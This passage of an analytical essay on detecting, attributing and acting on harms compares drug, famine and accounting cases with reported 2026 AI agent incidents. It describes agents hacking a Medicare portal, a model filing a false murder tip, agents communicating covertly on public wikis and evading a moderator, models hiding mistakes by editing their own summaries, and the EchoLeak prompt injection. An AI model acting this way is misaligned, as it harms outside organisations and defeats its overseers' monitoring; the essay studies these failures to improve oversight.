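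Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck launched in 1999, mainly for arthritis, raised the risk of heart attacks. Doctors noticed the heart attacks, but these were not unusual at their patients' age. Suppose a doctor has 200 patients on a harmless drug, and such patients have 0.78 serious cardiovascular events (chiefly heart attacks and strokes) per 100 people a year. The doctor should expect between one and two events a year. A drug that doubled the risk would produce about three, but a fifth of doctors whose patients took the harmless drug would also see three or more, so no individual doctor could have told the two drugs apart.

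In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients gave Merck a sign that its painkiller Vioxx might cause heart attacks. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4 per cent of the patients who took Vioxx and 0.1 per cent of those who took naproxen, an older painkiller. But nobody in the trial took a placebo, so there was no base rate to show which of the two drugs had changed the risk, and Merck could argue that naproxen had protected the heart.

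The placebo comparison came from the APPROVe trial, which Merck was running to find out whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps. Among its 2,586 participants, serious cardiovascular events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo, a ratio of 1.92. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. The trial recorded 46 events on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, which was just enough evidence to detect the harm, and the results were consistent with anything from an increase of about 20 per cent to a tripling. By a standard formula, researchers need about 3,000 patient-years in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from this base rate, and APPROVe had only slightly more than that. Detecting a 10 per cent increase would take about 210,000.

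The harm that was harder to see probably affected more people. David Graham, of the US Food and Drug Administration, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States alone.

Doctors knew about the malformed babies before anyone suspected a drug, but nobody could notice the extra heart attacks from Vioxx without comparing people who took it with people who did not. That comparison also identified the cause. When a harm adds to a common outcome, detection and attribution therefore usually happen together.

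### False harvest reports in the Great Leap Forward

Unlike the doctors who treated these patients, Chinese officials in 1958 had strong reasons to misreport what they saw. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to rapidly collectivise farming and industrialise China, officials who reported record harvests won praise, and those who reported ordinary ones risked denunciation. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, almost double the 195 million of the year before. In August 1959 it cut the figure to 250 million. Later official statistics put the harvest at about 200 million.

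The inflated reports did more damage than no reports would have done. The leaders believed they had a huge surplus, so they let the area sown with grain fall by about 9 per cent in 1959 and based state purchases on the inflated harvest figures. The state took about a quarter of the real harvest in 1957 and about 40 per cent in 1959 (67 million of 170 million tonnes), although it sold some of the 1959 grain back to the countryside. Most estimates of the deaths in the resulting famine lie between 15 and 45 million.

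Villagers and many local officials knew from the start that people were starving, but the people who controlled grain policy either did not hear about it or did not believe it. During a party meeting in Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and started a purge, after which few officials dared to report a shortage.

The leaders had earlier harvests as a baseline, which should have made anyone doubt that output had nearly doubled in a single year. They also had plenty of reports, but all the officials who wrote them had the same incentive to exaggerate, so the agreement between provinces did not show that the figures were accurate. The government needed a measurement that those officials could not influence, such as a surprise weighing of the grain in a sample of granaries. The statistical offices might have done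 this, but party committees had taken control of them.

### When AI adds to common harms

Some of the harms that people fear from AI would be as hard to see as those of Vioxx, because they would add to outcomes that are already common. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, and it raises the share who have an episode of depression during the year from 5 per cent to 5.1 per cent. That is 10,000 extra episodes on top of the 500,000 that would have happened anyway. Researchers would need about 750,000 people in each group of a trial for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the same chatbot led ten users to poison themselves with the same strange recipe, newspapers would probably report it within weeks, though it would have harmed a thousandth as many people.

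Effects on employment are also hard to detect because hiring rises and falls with the economy, and firms that adopt AI early may already differ from those that don't. An applicant who would have been hired if the employer had not bought an AI system has no way of knowing this, and so can't report it. As more firms adopt AI, it becomes harder to find an unaffected comparison group.

Developers could preserve a comparison group for a while by giving a new chatbot feature to randomly chosen users first. They would then have to measure users' wellbeing as well as how much they use the product, and follow them long enough to see a change.

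### Gaps in monitoring deployed systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected practitioners' accounts of what makes AI systems hard to monitor once they are in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops held in 2025, with more than 250 participants, and on 87 papers, and sorts the remarks and excerpts by theme. It is a good catalogue of difficulties, but it cannot show how often monitoring fails or which gap does the most damage.

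Harm can be hard to detect partly because the company that develops a model, the one that hosts it and the one that builds a product on it each see only part of what happens. Logs may also be scattered across many machines, and employees use AI through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may have no central operator to monitor it.

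Baselines are often missing. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established how well a system performed at the start, and wanted a review to be triggered when performance departed from that baseline by more than a set threshold. Baselines and thresholds are hard to set because a model may give different answers to the same question, and because the correct answers needed to check it are often late, expensive or unavailable. Some models have also been able to tell when developers were testing them, so their behaviour in tests may be a poor baseline for their behaviour in use. Some models' written reasoning has also become less informative to the people and programs that monitor it.

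People who notice a problem may not know where to report it. One participant was unsure whether misbehaviour by a model should be reported to the same place as an ordinary security flaw, and existing AI incident databases each use their own criteria. Participants complained that companies have little incentive to report, since disclosure can expose them to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets. This complaint may be partly out of date, because the workshops took place before the disclosures of 2026. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents that four large developers disclosed between July and October. But most concerned the developers' own training and tests, and companies that merely use AI may still have little reason to publish their failures.

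Incident reports are also poorly suited to detecting harms that make a common outcome more common. Rao and colleagues reviewed a paper that raises the question of how a reporting system could record a harm spread over thousands of people when no single case is visible. Workshop participants added that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which favours striking cases. A database built from such reports would probably include the ten poisonings but miss the 10,000 episodes of depression.

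Finally, someone has to read the alarms, and automated monitoring can produce far too many of them. Suppose agents carry out a million runs, 20 of which involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones will raise 18 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A reader would have to read more than 500 alarms for each real case. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer alarms but miss more of the bad runs.

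Checking a sample of the runs takes less work than checking them all, but it can miss rare incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company reviewed its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic examined more than 141,000 runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. If each incident took up a single run, a random sample of 10,000 runs would have missed all three about 80 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, someone who found nothing in that sample could only have concluded that the rate was probably below 1 in 3,300, when it was about 1 in 47,000. That conclusion would have been correct and fairly reassuring, even though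 three organisations had been hacked.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model with fewer safeguards than its public products. One task, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent found a way into non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files.

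The harm was small and attracted less criticism than the delays. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the site held aggregate statistics, OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. The team found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs, a review the company had begun because of the Hugging Face attack. So the evidence had been in OpenAI's records since June, but nobody had read it.

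OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, another 29 days later. It attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It was reasonable to check whether its product was responsible for the break-in, but a provisional warning would have let the website's owner start fixing the vulnerability a month earlier, while OpenAI continued to investigate.

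OpenAI sent its notice to an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the site, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the notice almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening, 89 days after the agent got in. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

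The notice also understated what had happened. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but according to IT-Online, the company's later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), includes credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI apologised in that statement and accepted that it should have responded better.

Services Australia might have noticed the intrusion without being warned. Its staff later checked OpenAI's account of the intrusion against the site's logs, so the logs probably contained some record of the agent's activity. But the agent had sent its commands through the site's public reporting interface, where they may have been hard to tell from ordinary requests.

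### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions barred logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, among other things, but not submitting forms. A monitor that looked only for breaches of the instructions might therefore have missed the tip.

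Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that nobody had forwarded it to the police department. Because the tip was marked as spam, detectives were not misled by it, but they also had no reason to look into where it came from. Even a detective who read it would have seen only a vague message from an apparent member of the public, since only Anthropic's records showed that a machine had made it up.

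Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, which is probably right about the damage. But the police called the delay unacceptable in a statement that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes at length.

### Two kinds of delay

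In their statement, the police complain of a two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" the tip, but these are separate problems that need different solutions. The developer can tell the people affected once it knows of the harm, but until then they can learn of it only from their own monitoring or from an outsider.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 18 June | 18 July |
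| Developer knew | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Affected party told | 10 September | 7 October |
| Days before the developer knew | Up to 55 | 72 |
| Days from then until it told them | At least 29 | 9 |
| Total | 84 | 81 |

The totals are almost the same but have different causes. If Anthropic had called the police as soon as it found the tip, it would have saved nine of the 81 days, and only better monitoring could have saved the rest. OpenAI could have saved at least 29 of its 84 days by telling the Australians at once. A legal duty to notify would shorten the delay between noticing and reporting, but it cannot make a company report what it has not noticed. If companies have to report everything they find, some may decide to look less carefully, unless the law also requires them to monitor.

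Anthropic's nine days suggest that a developer can check its facts in less than a month, although one web form is much easier to verify than a break-in. The Associated Press reports that Google confirmed in September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, that its model had broken into three companies in May. The two delays cannot be separated in this third case because the public dates do not show when Google first knew.

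These figures leave out incidents that nobody has discovered, which have longer delays, so 55 and 72 days probably understate how long such behaviour usually goes unnoticed.

Late detection can also make attribution impossible, because organisations delete old logs. The TechRadar article, whose author co-founded the security company Mitiga, says that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. A security company has an interest in recommending longer storage, but if Services Australia had kept its logs for 90 days, OpenAI's notice would have arrived six days before the agency deleted its record of the break-in.

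## Attribution: tracing harm to its cause

Services Australia's logs could probably show that someone had run commands on its Medicare site, but not that the intruder was an AI agent, what had led it there or who should be held responsible. People who ask what caused a harm may want to know any of these things, and each needs different evidence.

### Source, cause and responsibility

Suppose a hospital's infusion pump gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of a painkiller. A nurse can identify the pump as the source of the harm by following the tube from the patient's arm. An engineer may need weeks to find the cause inside the pump, such as software that drops a decimal point when someone types quickly. Who is responsible is a further question, because the manufacturer wrote the faulty software but the hospital may have ignored a correction the manufacturer sent out a year earlier.

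People can often answer one of these questions without the others. The nurse can disconnect the right pump without knowing anything about software, and a court can hold the manufacturer liable even if nobody finds the faulty line of code. Blaming someone can also discourage people from looking for the cause, as it did when railroad managers attributed coupling accidents to careless workers.

### How much attribution a fix needs

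Some failures can be corrected once their source is known, even if the mechanism is not. After doctors identified thalidomide as a cause of birth defects, Grünenthal could prevent more of them by withdrawing the drug. Nobody knew then how it damaged an embryo, and it was not until 2010 that researchers in Japan identified a protein it acts on.

AI developers can sometimes do the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users excessively. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recount in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had combined badly although each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI withdrew the whole update within days, which only required knowing which update had introduced the flattery.

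A fix based on a rough attribution usually removes harmless things along with the harmful one. Suppose an update contains three changes, only one of them caused the harm, and engineers put the probabilities at 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Undoing all three will work, but the company loses two harmless improvements. Undoing only the most likely cause keeps the other changes but leaves a 40 per cent chance that the fault remains. Further investigation is worthwhile if the harmless changes are valuable and the fix can wait.

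A wrong attribution can be worse than none, because people stop looking once they think they have found the cause, as OpenAI's responders did on 5 July.

### The excess fraction

When a harm adds to a common outcome, as Vioxx added to heart attacks, nobody can tell which cases are the extra ones. Epidemiologists can still estimate what share of the cases is extra. Write *R*<sub>1</sub> for the risk among people exposed to the suspected cause and *R*<sub>0</sub> for the risk they would have had without it. The relative risk, *RR*, is *R*<sub>1</sub> divided by *R*<sub>0</sub>, and the excess fraction is

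(*R*<sub>1</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / *R*<sub>1</sub> = 1 − 1/*RR*

Suppose 1,000 workers handle a solvent for ten years and 150 of them develop a lung disease. Among 1,000 similar workers who never handle the solvent, 100 develop it. The relative risk is 1.5, and 50 of the 150 cases are extra, so the excess fraction is one-third. If 300 of the solvent workers had fallen ill, the relative risk would be 3, and 200 of the 300 cases, or two-thirds, would be extra.

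| Example | Relative risk | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that raises depression from 5 to 5.1 per cent | 1.02 | 2% |
| Solvent, 150 cases against 100 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Vioxx in the APPROVe trial | 1.92 | 48% |
| Any exposure that doubles the risk | 2 | 50% |
| Solvent, 300 cases against 100 | 3 | 67% |

For a very rare outcome, the fraction can be close to 1. If a drug raised the risk of a birth defect from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, the relative risk would be 10,000, and nearly every case among exposed babies would be due to the drug. This is why doctors could attribute individual cases to thalidomide, but nobody could confidently do so for Vioxx.

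In an ordinary civil case, a claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Some American courts take this to mean a relative risk above 2, the point at which the excess fraction passes one half. Texas applies the rule strictly. In 2011 its Supreme Court overturned a verdict that the family of a man who died of a heart attack after taking Vioxx had won against Merck, because the family did not have enough reliable studies showing a doubled risk in patients like him. Based on the APPROVe trial alone, the excess fraction would be just below one half, but the trial was so small that the true figure could lie anywhere between about 17 and 67 per cent.

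Such a threshold compensates either everyone or no one. At a relative risk of 1.5, none of the 150 sick workers would win, although the solvent harmed at least 50 of them. At a relative risk of 3, all 300 sick workers could win, although 100 would probably have fallen ill anyway. None of the 510,000 depressed users in the chatbot example could meet the threshold.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected in 1988 that the excess fraction need not equal the probability that the exposure caused a given person's disease. The excess fraction counts only people who would otherwise have stayed healthy for the whole period. But the solvent may also have made the other 100 workers ill sooner than they would have been without it. In that case it contributed to all 150 cases, and the probability of causation is 100 per cent, though the relative risk is still 1.5.

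Exposure can also protect some people while it harms others. Suppose the solvent prevented 30 of the 100 cases that would have occurred anyway and caused 80 new ones. The total is again 150, but the solvent caused 53 per cent of them, so it is more likely than not to have caused any given case. The total is the same on each account, so counting cases cannot show which is true.

If the study is unbiased, the average probability of causation is at least the excess fraction. A relative risk above 2 is good evidence for a claimant with no unusual features, but a relative risk below 2 does not show that the defendant probably did not cause the harm. Courts that assume it does are wrongly favouring the defendant.

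The objection matters less to a regulator who wants to prevent harm. In both examples, banning the solvent would reduce the number of sick workers by 50 over the ten years, so the regulator can justify a ban without knowing which workers it would save.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, the British Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran the local branches, where staff regularly compared the cash with Horizon's figures. The sub-postmasters soon detected shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office blamed them and demanded the missing money. Between 1999 and 2015, it and other prosecutors obtained more than 900 convictions.

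The law made this attribution hard to challenge. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that a computer worked unless someone produced evidence that it didn't. Sub-postmasters had little chance of producing any, because Fujitsu held the records of known errors. Many also testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having the problem, which kept them from combining their cases.

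In 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

The Post Office could have tested much earlier whether dishonesty explained the shortfalls. Branches switched to Horizon at different times over about two years, so the branches still waiting to switch were a comparison group. If shortfalls rose in each branch after it switched, the software was a much more likely cause than sudden dishonesty among people the Post Office had trusted for years.

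### Leaded petrol

The makers of leaded petrol controlled most of the evidence about its harm. General Motors engineers discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and the additive went on sale in 1923. It killed several workers who made it, and nobody seriously doubted the source. It was harder to establish whether exhaust fumes harmed the public, and for about four decades most research on that question came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory in Cincinnati depended on the industry's money.

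Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested, including villagers in rural Mexico who had little contact with cars. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. But the villagers cooked and ate from lead-glazed pottery, so they were a poor baseline.

The geochemist Clair Patterson came across the problem while using lead to date the Earth. Contamination spoiled his samples until he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had mistaken a typical level of lead for a natural one, and that Americans carried roughly 100 times the natural amount. The natural baseline later came from old polar ice and ancient skeletons, because no living population could provide one.

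The United States began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s, and average blood lead fell by about 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980. The fall was strong evidence that petrol had been a major source, so the remedy also tested the attribution. Regulators could have run that test in a single city decades earlier if they had not first demanded proof.

### The German wiki

With AI agents, too, the organisation that runs the system usually holds the best evidence. In spring 2026, agents began leaving messages on DseWiki, a largely inactive German programming wiki that anyone could edit. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the first posts to 24 May. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and deleted them as spam.

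The agents returned in greater numbers and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They were apparently working on timed research questions and leaving answers for each other. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and started making backup copies whose names began with ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June and resumed briefly in early July.

Detection took nine days, but another 94 passed before anyone outside OpenAI publicly identified the source. On 4 September, independent researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published a report attributing the messages to OpenAI's agents. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. The edits also stopped abruptly after visits to the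 wiki from people or organisations linked to OpenAI web addresses.

The account names are weak evidence, because anyone can choose a name, and a moderator deleting spam had little reason to take them seriously. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 different names among the messages, but that doesn't establish how many agents there were. Some of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. The visits to the wiki in June are stronger evidence, because few people had reason to look at such an obscure site then, and fewer still could have switched the agents off.

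OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Willison quotes the Reuters story, in which unnamed people said company officials had already known about it for weeks. If so, the outsiders were working out something that OpenAI could have told them. Euronews (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

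Knowing the source in June would have helped the moderator, because deleting pages could not stop agents that were still running, and only OpenAI could turn them off. A message to the company on 2 June might have prevented the 13,000 edits two weeks later, though OpenAI might not have acted on it.

The attribution is confirmed, but the cause is still partly unknown because nobody outside OpenAI can say how the agents found this wiki. Willison suggests that later agents may have known about the site from training. They might also have found it by searching for old websites they could write to. If they searched for it, blocking them from writing to websites might be enough to prevent a recurrence, but if the model had learned to use the site in training, the habit could reappear wherever the block had a gap. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI ammette* notes that the researchers had only the agents' public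 posts, not the internal transcripts that might have settled the question.

Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts the wiki, told Reuters that responsibility lay "with the people and organizations behind it" and not with the machine (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). He could reach that view without knowing why the agents had chosen his site. The wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up, and Leitner said OpenAI had not been in touch.

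### Following the same traces elsewhere

The published messages made it easier to find others. Within hours, Wiedermann-Moeller, the researcher who had found the early probing of Hugging Face, gave the data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his group of volunteers found likely activity on at least 14 websites, most with only a handful of posts.

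Other investigators matched identical strings of data or looked for attempts to answer the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Satter and Seetharaman compared six sets of findings, in which the number of further sites ranged from about 10 to 23. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a useful trace left by accident. Agents had requested a single web address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and a public statistics page recorded the queries they had included in those requests.

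A matching phrase is good evidence that the same group of agents visited two sites, but it doesn't by itself show who ran the agents. The link to OpenAI depends on the evidence from the first wiki, so a mistake there would have carried over to every site that investigators matched with it. Axios reports that the volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

Researchers think these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because these had permission to read the web while the attackers had to break out of a closed environment. The distinction matters for a fix, since making a closed environment more secure would have no effect on agents that are already allowed to read the web.

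### The Canadian archive

Investigators could not confidently trace a similar incident in Canada to its cause. Transluce, a San Francisco research lab that monitors AI activity, found that agents had sent 899 search queries to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) reports that the queries concerned divorce records from 1905 to 1911 and that 13 contained code meant to find a vulnerability. The attempts apparently failed, and the Canadian government said it had no indication that anyone had compromised its systems.

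Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* reports that the lab Transluce did "not confidently attribute" the attempts to OpenAI, but called the tactics consistent with activity in the same period that it had attributed to the company. A record of the requests survives because a Portuguese web archive captured them. The published reports mention no account names or messages like those on the wiki.

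Evidence that fits one suspect may fit another equally well. Suppose investigators initially think OpenAI and another operator are equally likely to have run the agents, and that OpenAI's agents would use these tactics 80 per cent of the time. If other operators' agents would use them 40 per cent of the time, seeing the tactics raises the probability that OpenAI ran the agents from 50 to only 67 per cent. If others' agents would use them 2 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 98 per cent. Transluce's caution was reasonable, because many agents that cannot get the data they want might try the same simple tricks.

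OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials. The Associated Press still reported no firm attribution in a timeline of 24 October. Canada can repair its website without an attribution, but it needs one to know whom to ask for an explanation and whether the agents went on to try other government sites.

The operator can trace harm much more easily. On 28 July 2026, the security team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its own research systems during a test. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the team investigated and found agents it was testing had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The team knew which tests were running and could examine them, while Transluce had to work from another organisation's copy of the requests.

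### Finding the faulty step

Operators still have to work out what went wrong inside the system, which is particularly hard when several AI agents divide a task. One may plan the work while others search the web or write code. If the final answer is wrong, the error may be in the original plan, in the code or in how an agent read a web page forty steps earlier.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find such errors automatically. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then gave the logs to language models and compared three ways of searching them, including reading the whole log at once and going through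 it step by step.

The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Someone who relied on the best method to decide which step to repair would choose the wrong one about six times in seven. The figure for agents is also weaker than it looks, because a random guess in a team of three would be right a third of the time.

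Later methods do better by testing explanations instead of just looking for suspicious passages. In 2025 Alva West and colleagues had a model infer why a step might have gone wrong, propose a corrected action and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. On the same dataset, this method found the right step in about 47 per cent of the logs from automatically assembled systems, compared with 17 per cent for the baseline, and in 29 per cent of the logs from hand-built systems, compared with 12 per cent. AI models have improved a great deal since, so current systems may do better.

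These tests are easier than most real investigations in one respect, because the logs are complete and each failure has a marked answer. They also assume that one decisive step exists, so Leveson's objection to chains of events applies to them too. If two agents make choices that look compatible and cause a failure only in combination, correcting either might save the task, but the rule picks the earlier one only because it came first.

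A correct attribution may be too shallow to prevent a repeat. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents with AI agents into three groups. System factors include training and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term doesn't imply that agents think like people. Finding the step where an agent erred identifies a cognitive error, but the engineer also needs to know what made the error likely.

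Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public information does not show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as an outsider's and obeyed anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might solve the first problem but not the second. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need the agent's logs and Microsoft's records of the fix to judge whether the fix was adequate.

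### Memory and runs that do not repeat

When an agent keeps notes between tasks, harm can appear months after its cause. Suppose an office assistant reads a fraudulent web page in March and saves false bank details for a supplier. In April it uses the note to build a payment routine, and in June the routine sends money to a criminal. In the June log, the agent correctly follows its own instructions, so an investigator might blame the payment software.

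In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey research on agents that change their own memory, skills or working rules in this way. They warn that a test that only checks whether a bad action was blocked cannot show whether its cause was repaired. Deleting the note in June would leave the payment routine in place. Most of the work they review is about preventing or blocking bad actions, and they found little evidence on how to repair everything that resulted from a bad memory.

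The March log may also have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. An investigator who started in June could read the note but might have no record of where it came from.

Harm is also harder to trace because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in 2 per cent of runs. An investigator who repeats the task 20 times has a 33 per cent chance of seeing the mistake at least once, and needs about 150 runs to raise that to 95 per cent. If the investigator stopped after 20 runs without seeing the mistake, they might conclude that the user had caused the problem, much as the Post Office blamed its sub-postmasters for errors it could not reproduce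 on demand.

By the same arithmetic, twenty clean runs after a repair would be likely even if the repair had done nothing. The test may also no longer match the incident if the website has changed or the developer has replaced the model.

Agents also write some of the records that investigators rely on, and those records can be misleading. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes OpenAI models that hid mistakes by altering the summaries they used to continue their work. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives the rate as 2.15 per cent of monitored summaries during one model's training and 0.27 per cent during its successor's. Investigators therefore need a separate record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot edit.

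### Logs and agent identifiers

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete records of an agent's inputs and outputs, including those of the software around the model. They also recommend recording the exact model version, its settings, and a history of changes. Each record helps with a different part of an investigation.

| What investigators want to know | Record that would help |
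|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and who ran it | An identifier on each request, and a register of operators |
| What the agent had read | Prompts, web pages, tool results and stored memories |
| Whether an update introduced the fault | A history of changes to the model and its software |
| Whether the failure can happen again | The model version, its settings and the random seed |

Reusing the random seed, the number that initializes the model's random choices, makes a rerun more similar to the original run, but small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can still change the result. For agents with memory, the records would also have to link each stored note to the event that produced it.

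Keeping every log forever would be expensive and would expose a lot of private information. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard retention period, with longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions. This is a sensible compromise for harms that are discovered quickly, but it helps less with an agent that looked harmless when it saved the note, because nobody would have known to keep that log.

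An outsider can't use a company's logs without knowing which company to ask. An agent identifier would solve that problem. Each request an agent sends would carry a code, much like a car's number plate, that a website could look up to find the operator. The name OpenAIResearcher did not serve as such an identifier, since anyone could have typed it. A reliable identifier needs a digital signature that only the operator can produce and that any website can check.

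The operator should add the signature at the point where traffic leaves its network, because an agent that can sign its own traffic might omit or misuse the signature. Traffic from an agent that had escaped through an unmonitored route would still be unsigned. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own machine could also send unsigned requests, and websites could not block all unsigned requests without blocking ordinary visitors. An identifier would therefore help most with companies that follow the rules but lose track of their agents.

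If the requests had been signed, the Canadian archive could have asked the operator for an explanation as soon as it noticed the attempts. The moderator of the German wiki would have known on 2 June whom to contact, but would still have had no power to make OpenAI stop its agents.

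## Authority: having the standing to act

People who notice a harm and trace its cause often, like the wiki moderator, have no power to order a change. Those who do have the power may not know about the problem, or may have a reason to leave it alone.

### The parts of authority

Suppose an engineer reports that the beams in a shopping centre's car park are rusting through. Three people could close it, but none of them does. The manager has not read the report. The owner has read it but would lose the Christmas trade. The city's building inspector has read it and would lose nothing if the car park closed, but he is afraid that the owner will sue him.

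Authority has four parts. *Recognised power* means a law, a contract or a job gives someone the right to order a change, and others will obey. *Access to the facts* means this person knows about the harm and its cause, or can find out. *Independence* means they do not share the interests of whoever is at fault. *Willingness* means they will use the power despite the trouble it may bring them. In the car park, the manager lacks the facts, the owner lacks independence and the inspector lacks willingness. Each part is held by someone, but nobody acts because no one person has all four.

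Independence matters even when everyone is honest. Suppose closing the car park costs $2 million and a collapse would do $50 million of damage. Closing it is worthwhile if the probability of a collapse is above 4 per cent. But if the owner would pay only $5 million of the damage, and shoppers and insurers would bear the rest, closing would save the owner money only if the probability were above 40 per cent. An owner who honestly put the risk at 20 per cent would keep the car park open. An inspector may have the opposite bias. If the city would blame him for a collapse but never for a needless closure, he might close the car park at a risk of 1 per cent.

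### Why those who know often cannot act

Organisations usually reserve expensive decisions, such as a shutdown, for senior people, who can weigh them against everything else the organisation is doing. But the people who work with the equipment see its faults first, and each manager between the two groups may decide that a warning isn't worth passing on. If each of four managers passes on a warning with probability 0.8, it reaches the top only 41 per cent of the time.

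The gap between knowledge and authority is wider across organisations than within one. Legislatures give regulators the power to act, but the regulated companies hold most of the evidence. Outsiders may know about a harm because they are suffering it, and still have no right to demand a change.

Speaking up can also be risky. Nolan reports that unnamed OpenAI employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the German wiki, though OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. People with power sometimes prefer not to know about a problem, because an executive who read a warning and ignored it is easier to blame than one who never saw it.

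### From grievance to court

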